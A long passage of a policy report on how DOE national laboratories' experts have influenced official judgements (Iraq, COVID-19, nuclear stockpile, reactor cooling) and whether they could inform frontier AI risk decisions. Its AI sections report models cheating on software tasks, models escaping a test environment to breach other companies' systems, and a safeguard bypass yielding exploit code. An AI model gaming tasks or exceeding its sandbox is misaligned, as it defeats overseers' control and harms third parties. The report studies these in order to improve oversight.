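In October 2002, the agencies settled their joint position in a formal document called a National Intelligence Estimate. Most of them called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and thought Iraq would probably have a bomb within the decade. DOE used its formal right to be heard and dissented about the tubes, and the State Department's intelligence bureau sided with it. Both explained their reasons at length in the document.

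But DOE agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, and reports that it had sought uranium in Africa. The WMD Commission considered this position flawed, because the other evidence was thin and the documents behind the main African report were forged. A DOE analyst who had attended the meetings denied that anyone had pressured the department, but admitted that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

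Brookings calls DOE the only consistent bright spot in the affair. That is fair about the tubes, but the State Department's bureau did better on the larger question, despite having much less technical expertise. DOE would still have supported the estimate's main conclusion even if every agency had accepted its analysis of the tubes.

The dissent also received less attention as the conclusions reached more senior people. In December 2002 the CIA prepared a paper for the President on Iraq's weapons declaration. The paper had "U.S. analysis" in its title but left out the objections of DOE and the State Department. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that administration officials played down both dissents in public.

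The CIA kept testing the tubes without DOE's help. In January 2003 it reported that one had spun successfully at 90,000 revolutions a minute, the speed a working centrifuge would need. In May it corrected the report, disclosing that in 31 tests only one tube had reached that speed without apparent damage, for 65 minutes. DOE pointed out that a rotor has to run for years, so it should survive about 20 per cent above its working speed, or 108,000 revolutions a minute. These tubes failed between 96,000 and 100,100. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that DOE had not taken part because the CIA was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

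The United States had invaded Iraq by the time of the corrected report. Investigators in Iraq found no sign that the country had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, and concluded that it had wanted the tubes for rockets.

### Why DOE's experts lost the argument

The WMD Commission blamed an assumption that had hardened over time, and found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts. In 1991 the agencies had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought, and they were determined not to underestimate it again. When Iraq claimed that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Its analysts then treated evidence for rockets as evidence of deception, so almost nothing could have changed their minds.

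The way the agencies reached agreement also contributed. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) argued that it allowed weak evidence to outweigh strong evidence. At the meeting on the estimate, two agencies that specialise in intercepted messages and satellite pictures sided with the CIA. Their support should have counted for very little on a question about the thickness of a metal tube.

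### Where COVID-19 came from

In May 2020, Livermore scientists studying the origin of the pandemic wrote a classified assessment of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studied coronaviruses. They concluded that all the conditions for an accidental release of a modified virus had been present there, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe for potential coronavirus release*. They found that such a release could have happened, which is a much weaker finding than that it did.

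President Biden ordered a wider intelligence review into the origin of COVID-19 in 2021 and brought the national laboratories into it. DOE was undecided at first. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that by February 2023 DOE considered a laboratory leak the most likely explanation, with low confidence, and had sent a classified report to the White House and key members of Congress.

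CBS News noted that DOE's laboratories employ some of the government's best-qualified biologists. Its sources could not say whether "low confidence" meant that the evidence was poor or that there was little of it, and they thought that DOE's new view might be independent of Livermore's earlier work. It is therefore hard to tell how much the laboratories influenced DOE's change of view.

New intelligence probably did not drive the Energy Department's (DOE's) shift toward the lab-leak theory, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Energy Department's lab-leak pivot likely not driven by new intelligence, records suggest*. The group campaigns for the release of such records and obtained these by suing DOE. The records also show that other agencies had garbled DOE's contribution to the 2021 review. In 2022, some members of the House intelligence committee were confused about what DOE had concluded,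 and the intelligence director's office had to go back to the department for help.

DOE persuaded few other agencies, if any, and nothing made public so far shows that any agency changed its judgement because of DOE. In February 2023 four agencies leaned towards a natural origin with low confidence, the FBI favoured a leak with moderate confidence, and two, including the CIA, were undecided, according to NPR Illinois (2023). The CIA came to favour a leak in January 2025, with low confidence. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint estimates, still favoured a natural origin. According to the memo, two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, but their names remain secret.

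The other agencies may have been right to keep their judgements. Nobody has established where the virus came from, and they had no obvious reason to defer to DOE if it was interpreting the same incomplete evidence. DOE's experts could measure the tubes themselves, but the most useful evidence about the virus's origin, such as the Wuhan laboratory's records and early samples from patients, was in China.

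Some analysts may also have had reasons to keep quiet. Whistleblowers have alleged that colleagues with unpopular views on COVID's origin suffered career setbacks (The Washington Times, 2026). The intelligence director's office has referred several of these allegations to an inspector general. Outsiders can't yet judge the quality of DOE's reasoning. In September, the department was still responding to a request for its assessment (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). A retired CIA officer disputes the government's claim that it cannot release more of the intelligence reports (Kamb, 2026).

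### The yearly report on nuclear weapons

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and since the mid-1990s the weapons laboratories have assessed every year whether the ageing weapons remain safe and reliable. Congress made this a legal duty in 2002. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia must each report in writing by 1 December and state whether any problem is serious enough to require a nuclear test.

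Each laboratory must also set up a "red team", including experts from another laboratory, to challenge its conclusions, and the director must summarise the team's findings. Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear parts of the weapons, also review each other's work. A Livermore physicist can make her own calculations for a Los Alamos warhead and may notice an error that its designers have missed for years.

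The Secretaries of Energy and Defense can add comments to the directors' reports, but they must send the reports unchanged to the President, who must forward them to Congress. This protects dissent because a director who reports a defect is only doing what the law requires. A director who would rather avoid trouble can't stay silent about a defect without signing a report he knows is misleading. No official can remove an inconvenient opinion before it reaches the President, as the CIA did with DOE's view of the tubes.

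Before this law, a technical warning could take much longer to have any effect. In 1974 engineers at Sandia warned that some older weapons might go off in an accident, such as a fire on an aircraft. The Air Force still kept one of them, a short-range missile, loaded on bombers ready for take-off. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed it in 1990, after the laboratory directors told Congress about the danger.

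By law, the President receives the directors' advice, but he does not have to follow it. Up to the mid-2020s the government reported year after year that it had no technical need for a nuclear test. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered testing to resume, citing other countries' programmes rather than a defect in American weapons. His Energy Secretary said soon afterwards that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

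Critics object that the laboratories stand to gain from finding problems, because Congress may then pay for repairs, new equipment or entirely new warheads, and the laboratories would do much of the work. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found that existing programmes could keep the warheads working for decades. The three laboratory directors told a member of Congress that the group's public summary understated the difficulties. They may well have been right, since they knew the weapons better than anyone, but they also had the most to gain if Congress believed them.

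Peer review between Los Alamos and Livermore catches errors well, but it is a weaker remedy for this conflict of interest because both laboratories benefit from a larger weapons budget. A House committee saw a similar problem in 2004. It asked for experts "who are not, and have not been, part of the NNSA weapons complex" to weigh NNSA's spending plans against DOE's other needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration* (2006).

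Most of the yearly reports are secret, so outsiders can't count how often a director's warning has changed a decision. The procedure is better evidence of how a government can make sure it hears its experts than of how often it agrees with them.

### Emergency cooling at the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the laboratories before DOE, the job of both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the late 1960s power companies were ordering many large reactors, whose safety depended on emergency cooling. If a main pipe broke, the cooling water would escape as steam, and pumps would have to flood the core with more water before the fuel melted.

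The AEC paid researchers at Oak Ridge and at a test site in Idaho to study whether this would work. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water never reached the model core, because steam carried it out through the break. The model was far too small to prove that a real reactor would fail the same way, but the result gave the researchers good reason to distrust the computer programs the AEC relied on to license reactors.

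The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971 and continued to license reactors. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the rules, and the AEC opened a public hearing in January 1972 that lasted more than a year. At the hearing, the critics' lawyers could question the AEC's own researchers, several of whom shared the critics' doubts.

These researchers had been in a weak position inside the AEC. Milton Shaw, who controlled their budgets, also led the development of new reactors, and his priority was a new type called the breeder. The researchers complained that he had cut their funding and restricted what they could report. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, told the AEC's chairman in 1972 that he distrusted the computer programs. He lost his job the next year, and later wrote that his views had no longer suited the AEC's leaders.

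The hearing led to changes. In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw left. That December the AEC lowered the maximum temperature allowed for a reactor's fuel casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and set stricter limits on damage to the casing. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the promotion of nuclear power to another agency, which later became part of DOE. The cooling dispute was only one reason for the split, but it had shown why one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power.

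Larger tests in Idaho, starting in 1978, showed that emergency cooling worked better than the computer programs had predicted. The researchers had been right that the AEC lacked the evidence for its confidence, although the reactors were safer than some researchers had feared.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Iraq's tubes | COVID-19 | Nuclear weapons | Reactor cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the laboratories have unique knowledge? | Yes | Only partly | Yes | Yes |
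| Did they have a formal right to be heard? | Yes, through DOE's dissent | Yes, through DOE's assessment | Yes, directly to the President | Not before the hearing |
| Were they separate from the promoters? | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Were leaders already committed to an answer? | Yes | Some may have been | Usually less so | Yes |
| Did their experts change the official judgement? | No | Very little | Probably often, but the reports are secret | Yes, after outside pressure |

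DOE's specialists knew more about centrifuges than anyone at the CIA, and the AEC's researchers had done the cooling tests themselves, but both groups at first failed to persuade officials. In the case of the tubes, most of the decision-makers could not check the technical claims themselves, and the CIA could always find another supposed expert who agreed with it.

A formal right to be heard is worth more the higher the experts' own words reach in government. DOE could write a dissent into the estimate, but officials could leave it out of later papers. The directors' yearly reports reach the President intact. The AEC's researchers had no comparable right, and their views came out only when people the AEC did not employ questioned them at a public hearing.

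The importance of separation from the promoters is harder to assess. The AEC case is strong evidence that researchers suffer when their funder also promotes the technology. Yet the weapons laboratories design the weapons they assess, and their advice still carries great weight. This may be because they can report a fault without threatening their own programme, since a serious warhead defect would bring them more work. In the AEC's case, a serious defect in emergency cooling threatened its plans for nuclear power.

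The leaders' prior commitments probably mattered most in the case of the tubes. The CIA had decided the tubes were for centrifuges before it looked closely at whether they were for rockets, and DOE did not want to be the agency that denied, just before a war, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A stronger right to dissent might have brought the argument about the tubes to the President sooner, but it would not have made DOE more willing to dissent on whether Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

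Four chosen cases can prove very little. The tubes and the cooling dispute are famous because something went wrong and people investigated it. When officials accept a laboratory's advice, there is usually no inquiry or book, so these cases probably make the experts look less influential than they are. The outcomes are also hard to compare, because the origin of COVID-19 is still unknown and most of the weapons reports are secret. Even if each of the four factors had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four.

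## Would independent capacity change official judgements of frontier AI risk?

Independent capacity would probably change some official judgements about hacking and nuclear weapons, but few about loss of control under present arrangements. In 2026 officials in Washington and London acted within days when someone showed them that a model could hack. But they did not always rely on their own experts. In June the American government forced two models offline because of a company's report, although government testers had helped check one model's safeguards before its release.

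### Four steps from a finding to a decision

A laboratory's work can change an official judgement only if four things happen in turn. The laboratory has to learn something that the companies have not already told the government. The officials who decide have to receive it, believe it and then act on it. If any step fails, the decision stays as it was, so the chances multiply:

chance of a change = P(new knowledge) × P(received) × P(believed) × P(acted on)

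Each P is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have. Suppose a laboratory has an 80 per cent chance of learning something new, and each of the three later steps has a 50 per cent chance. The chance of a change in official judgement is then 10 per cent. Better tests and computers might make the first step certain, but that would raise the chance of a change only to 12.5 per cent. A law ensuring that every finding reached the right official would instead raise it to 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why DOE could spend a great deal on computers and still have little influence.

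A laboratory can report more than one finding. If ten findings each had a 10 per cent chance of changing a decision, and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one would do so. The outcomes probably wouldn't be unrelated, because an official who ignores a laboratory's first report is likely to ignore its second.

Independent capacity could also make officials less alarmed. A test showing that a frightening model is no better than its predecessors is as useful to them as one that uncovers a new danger.

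### Where each kind of risk gets stuck

The ratings below are rough judgements about the United States in late 2026.

| Step | Hacking | Nuclear and biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | Some, especially about attacks on machinery | A lot on nuclear weapons, less on biology | Little without much more research |
| Received | Likely, if NSA asks for it | Uncertain since June 2026 | Uncertain, as no public directive asks for it |
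| Believed | Likely | Likely for nuclear weapons, less so for biology | Uncertain |
| Acted on | Likely | Uncertain | Unlikely so far |

Officials are most ready to act on hacking, but the developers, NSA, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already test for it. A national laboratory might add most on attacks against physical equipment. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving the computers that control industrial machinery. The model failed, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions against concluding that it is bad at attacking machinery. A newer version has since completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.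 DOE's laboratories work on reactors and the electricity grid, so they could help to build harder simulations.

A national laboratory can learn things about nuclear weapons that no company could, and officials would probably believe NNSA on the subject. But the finding may not reach them, because DOE no longer has a public duty to report such tests to the President. Sometimes the government need not act because the company does, as when Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with NNSA's help. In biology, conclusive evidence is harder to get. The Los Alamos experiment with ten volunteers could not show whether a chatbot helped them, and an official who favoured releasing the model could fairly point that out.

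Independent capacity is least likely to change official judgements about loss of control, because the tests are hard to interpret and even a clear result may have no obvious recipient. METR, a non-profit evaluator, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI seemed to be catching such behaviour, but warned that future models might hide it better. The government did ask OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, but reportedly because of concerns about hacking, and there is no sign that the cheating influenced the request.

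### Why officials might listen to a laboratory

Officials cannot easily check what a company tells them about its own model. The company may play down a danger to protect its sales, or exaggerate one because a model that seems too dangerous to release also seems very capable. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some announcements about dangerous AI are part of the publicity developers need to keep attracting investment. When a company announces that its new model threatens national security, a sceptical minister may wonder whether the claim is marketing. She needs an assessment from someone who has tested the model and has no financial interest in it.

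Many staff at the national laboratories have security clearances, and a weapons scientist gains nothing if one company's model reaches the market before another's. The laboratories do accept free tools and computing from developers, which makes them less independent, but they still have much less at stake than a developer does.

Some researchers want governments to go further and build AI themselves. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, argue for "public AI", models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. They argue that building and running a model gives an institution practical experience that it cannot get from regulation, even if it supervises AI companies as closely as electricity suppliers are supervised. They admit that a public model has to compete with private ones or risk irrelevance. Their argument about expertise does not depend on the model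 being very good, however, because government staff could still learn from building a weaker one.

An engineer at Argonne who has trained a large model can tell which of a company's explanations are plausible, but that helps a White House official only if he asks her. Laboratory expertise improves the first of the four steps, and the third if officials know and trust the experts, but it does not help the message reach officials.

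Public AI would also restore some of the knowledge of AI systems that governments lost as research moved into companies. Vincent and colleagues point out that developers now reveal very little about how they design their systems. An outside tester may misread results without knowing whether an answer came from one model or several, or what filters it passed through. The Commerce Department's early testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release. But the agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service.

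Hands-on work can also make an abstract risk concrete. A minister is more likely to remember watching a model work its way through a copy of a company's network than reading a benchmark score, especially if someone beside her can stop the exercise and explain each move.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies shared AI resources, including public computers and evaluations, using rules that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in long-lived commons such as fisheries. One rule is that the people who monitor a resource should answer to those who use it. A laboratory's testers answer to DOE and their contractor, so by this standard even a publicly owned testing programme would be only partly public.

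### Why better evidence might change little

Companies have themselves published much of the alarming evidence, so officials who did nothing in 2026 could hardly blame a lack of disclosure. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. OpenAI and Meta have since disclosed break-ins by their own models.

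But the companies chose what to disclose, and outsiders cannot tell what else they know. Their candour about hacking is welcome, but independent testing is most valuable for dangers that a developer has missed or would rather not discuss. The published warnings are therefore poor evidence that such testing is unnecessary.

A more serious objection is that officials often disagree about values and about China, and evidence cannot settle those disagreements. The Congressional Research Service observes that the June executive order treats advanced AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. If Oak Ridge proved that a new model could break into most company networks, one official might want to delay its release, while another who also believed the finding might want NSA to use the model before China built its own. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports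 that the British government has also struggled to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

Evidence can still affect arguments for racing China, because they usually rely on a claim about how close China is. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind bears directly on that claim. A laboratory could make the same estimate for every Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone's permission.

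Secrecy limits how many people a finding can persuade. NNSA has good reasons to keep its nuclear results secret, but most members of Congress will never read them and outside scientists cannot correct them. An official who dislikes a secret finding can ignore it with little political risk.

DOE also promotes AI itself. In its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), Darío Gil presents the Genesis projects as a way to get real scientific results from "the promise of Super Intelligence for science". The projects, which include tools for managing underground reservoirs and designing microchips, are harmless, but a department that promotes "Super Intelligence" would find it awkward to warn the President about superintelligence. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict over reactor safety. NNSA is partly separate from the rest of DOE, but both answer to the Secretary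 of Energy, who is responsible for Genesis.

### Who supplied the evidence in 2026?

Three episodes in 2026 allow a rough test of these arguments.

| Episode | Main source of the evidence | Had government testers examined the models? | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic, then Britain's institute | Yes, in Britain | British ministers warned businesses |
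| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Amazon | Yes, but the results seem to have had little influence | The Commerce Department imposed export controls |
| Breaches by AI agents, July and August | OpenAI and Meta | Not publicly known | The White House finished a framework it had already ordered |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The company made that decision itself and also supplied the first evidence, reporting that the model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

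Britain's institute then tested how well Mythos Preview could hack. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises in breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step network attack that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in three of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By July the strongest closed models were finishing the attack six or seven times in 10.

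As in the later test of Kimi K3, nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute cautioned that the model might have failed against a well-protected company. But the model was still improving when it reached its 100-million-token limit, so a determined attacker could probably get more out of it. An official deciding whether to warn hospitals and banks needs to know both facts.

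British ministers used the finding at once. On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders that the institute had found Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They asked companies to discuss cybersecurity at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for free official warnings. These steps were voluntary, and the ministers acknowledged that they recommended the same ones against ordinary attacks.

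The test therefore affected how the ministers described the threat more than how they responded to it. They might have written a similar letter without the institute, since Anthropic had already announced what the model could do. But they would then have been repeating a company's claim about its own product, which businesses would have had more reason to dismiss.

Anthropic says it began working with US officials in about late April on the approach that became the June executive order. The timing suggests that Mythos helped prompt the order. If so, a developer's disclosure had more effect on US policy than any published government test that year.

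### The June suspension

In June officials acted on a report from Amazon. Its researchers had found a way to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

According to a single unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Jassy himself went to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it stood to lose money from a suspension. That made its warning more credible, but Amazon was not a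 neutral examiner.

The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on 12 June and gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order also covered the company's foreign employees.

Anthropic later tried the same task on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, anything the technique gave attackers was easily available elsewhere.

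A national laboratory could probably have made this comparison in a day or two. It would have needed Amazon's report and models already available to the public, but no help from Anthropic. This is the clearest case in 2026 where an independent test might have made officials less alarmed.

Officials probably would not have waited for the result. The government already had people who could judge the report. Its testers had joined the attempts to break Fable's safeguards before the release, and Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The officials who made the decision evidently did not think they needed that opinion first. They probably would not have consulted a second group of experts at Livermore either, unless a rule had required it.

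The public knows of CAISI's verdict only from the company whose model CAISI tested. That is a good reason to let CAISI publish its own results, including those that favour a company.

The episode did give the government more influence over developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no law requires such approval. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also offered technical staff and a lot of computing power for government tests. The offer would make testing easier, but testers would depend on the developer for computing power as well as the model, even though DOE could easily supply the computing power.

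### When agents broke into other companies

In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had escaped from a test environment it believed was isolated. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August Meta reported that its AI had also hacked another company.

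These incidents came closer to loss of control than any others that year, but experts disagree about whether they qualify. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that OpenAI's models followed their instructions to find complex routes through a computer system. On this view, OpenAI's staff failed by removing safeguards without making sure the test environment was sealed.

A national laboratory could help settle the question by rebuilding the exercise on a computer with no outside connection, placing an imitation company outside the test boundary, and running the test several hundred times. In half of the runs, staff would explicitly tell the model to stay inside the boundary. If the models nearly always complied, Woodward and Rogoyski would be largely right, and clearer instructions and better barriers would be most of the remedy. If the models often left anyway, officials would have evidence of loss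 of control that a company's incident report could not provide.

The laboratory could begin with open-weight models, but it would need OpenAI's models and consent to learn about the July incident. A model might also recognise the imitation company as part of a test. Even so, this experiment would be more directly relevant to the July incident than the White House's framework is.

The White House finished that framework weeks after the first breach (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but President Trump had ordered it in early June. It does not cover accidents in a developer's own tests. Some lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In September, after the breaches, the President called for a voluntary safety pact, but it left companies to police themselves.

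A laboratory that tested only finished models would not have prevented these incidents or known about them. Officials learned of them because OpenAI and Meta disclosed them. If a developer wanted to hide a similar accident, a legal duty to report it would be more useful to the government than another supercomputer.

### What Britain's institute has changed

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best available comparison, because it has tested frontier models since 2023 without trying to build one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of weaknesses in models before release and recruited leading specialists despite paying less than companies do. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

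The institute cannot compel a developer to share anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it relies on companies' goodwill and that its access has been under threat. The June order exposed another weakness, because it covered all foreign nationals and government users in allied countries lost the two models without warning. British testers would presumably have lost access too, even if Anthropic had wanted to keep working with them. American laboratories would have been better placed, although they employ many foreign scientists.

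The institute's findings reach ministers, but they can change as officials pass them on. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that Mythos was "substantially" more capable than earlier models. About a week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services that the institute had found it "incrementally" more capable. Ofcom still called this a clear escalation, so the operators probably understood the warning, but the two letters gave different impressions of how large the jump was.

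The ministers also wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. According to The Decoder, the institute had estimated a doubling time for hacking ability of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Ability grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. The ministers may have had a newer estimate, but they gave no range for the four-month figure and applied it to frontier models' capabilities in general.

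These distortions are small and much milder than the CIA's treatment of DOE's views on Iraq's tubes. The institute also publishes its main results, so anyone can compare the ministers' wording with the original.

The institute may also have influenced the government on loss of control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that nations must agree on a principle that humans always keep control of AI systems. Ten minutes after announcing this, his office published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's directors had written the day before. The timing suggests that the statement and the letter were connected, but the letter could have persuaded him or merely supported something he had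 already decided to say. A summer of widely reported breaches had also given him other reasons to speak.

British law has changed much less than ministers' language. The institute had been testing models for three years when, in November, a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The committee said, among other things, that Britain had no legal power to obtain models or stop dangerous systems, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no mandatory incident reports.

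Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. One likely difficulty is that companies might become less willing to give access voluntarily if the institute's staff campaigned to make it compulsory. DOE's laboratories would face the same problem under the present American system.

Britain's experience is fairly strong evidence that a government can learn a lot about frontier models without training one, though weaker evidence that this knowledge leads to decisions. The institute has clearly helped ministers issue better warnings, but there is little public evidence that it has persuaded them to impose anything on a developer.

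### Another racer and another target

Some opponents of a public frontier project fear that it would make the risks worse. DOE would compete with companies for the same chips and engineers, giving both a reason to hurry. China might treat an American government project as a weapons programme, particularly since the Genesis order compares its mission to the Manhattan Project. DOE could say that the model was only for research, but Chinese officials would have no way to check.

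A model trained by DOE would also be a new target for theft. A model with 2.3 trillion weights, the size that would suit a 90-day run on Solstice, takes up about 2.3 terabytes at one byte per weight, which would fit on a portable drive. If DOE made the model widely available, as supporters of public AI would like, it would also have to prevent misuse. Vincent and colleagues accept that full transparency can conflict with safety.

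These are good reasons not to build a public frontier model just to improve official judgement. DOE can avoid most of these problems by evaluating models instead of building one. A large set of hacking tests takes about 1/700,000 of the computing used in a frontier training run, so it would hardly affect the supply of chips. Evaluation also produces no new frontier model for China to match or steal.

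Some risk would remain. A laboratory that held a company's weights would have one more copy to guard. If its staff removed the safeguards during a test, they would create a more dangerous version than the one the company sells. Their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities could also help developers improve the next one. But DOE can choose to hold weights only when an online connection isn't enough, whereas a project to train a frontier model has to create and keep them.

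Evaluation alone gives up part of what Vincent and colleagues want, because people who only test models don't learn how to build them. DOE could recover much of that experience by training small models. The experiment with 20 small models described earlier would take about 1/30,000 of the computing used in a frontier run, and it would not lead anyone in China or the United States to speed up AI development. To learn what happens in the largest runs, DOE's staff would still need a developer's training records or a place beside its engineers during a run.
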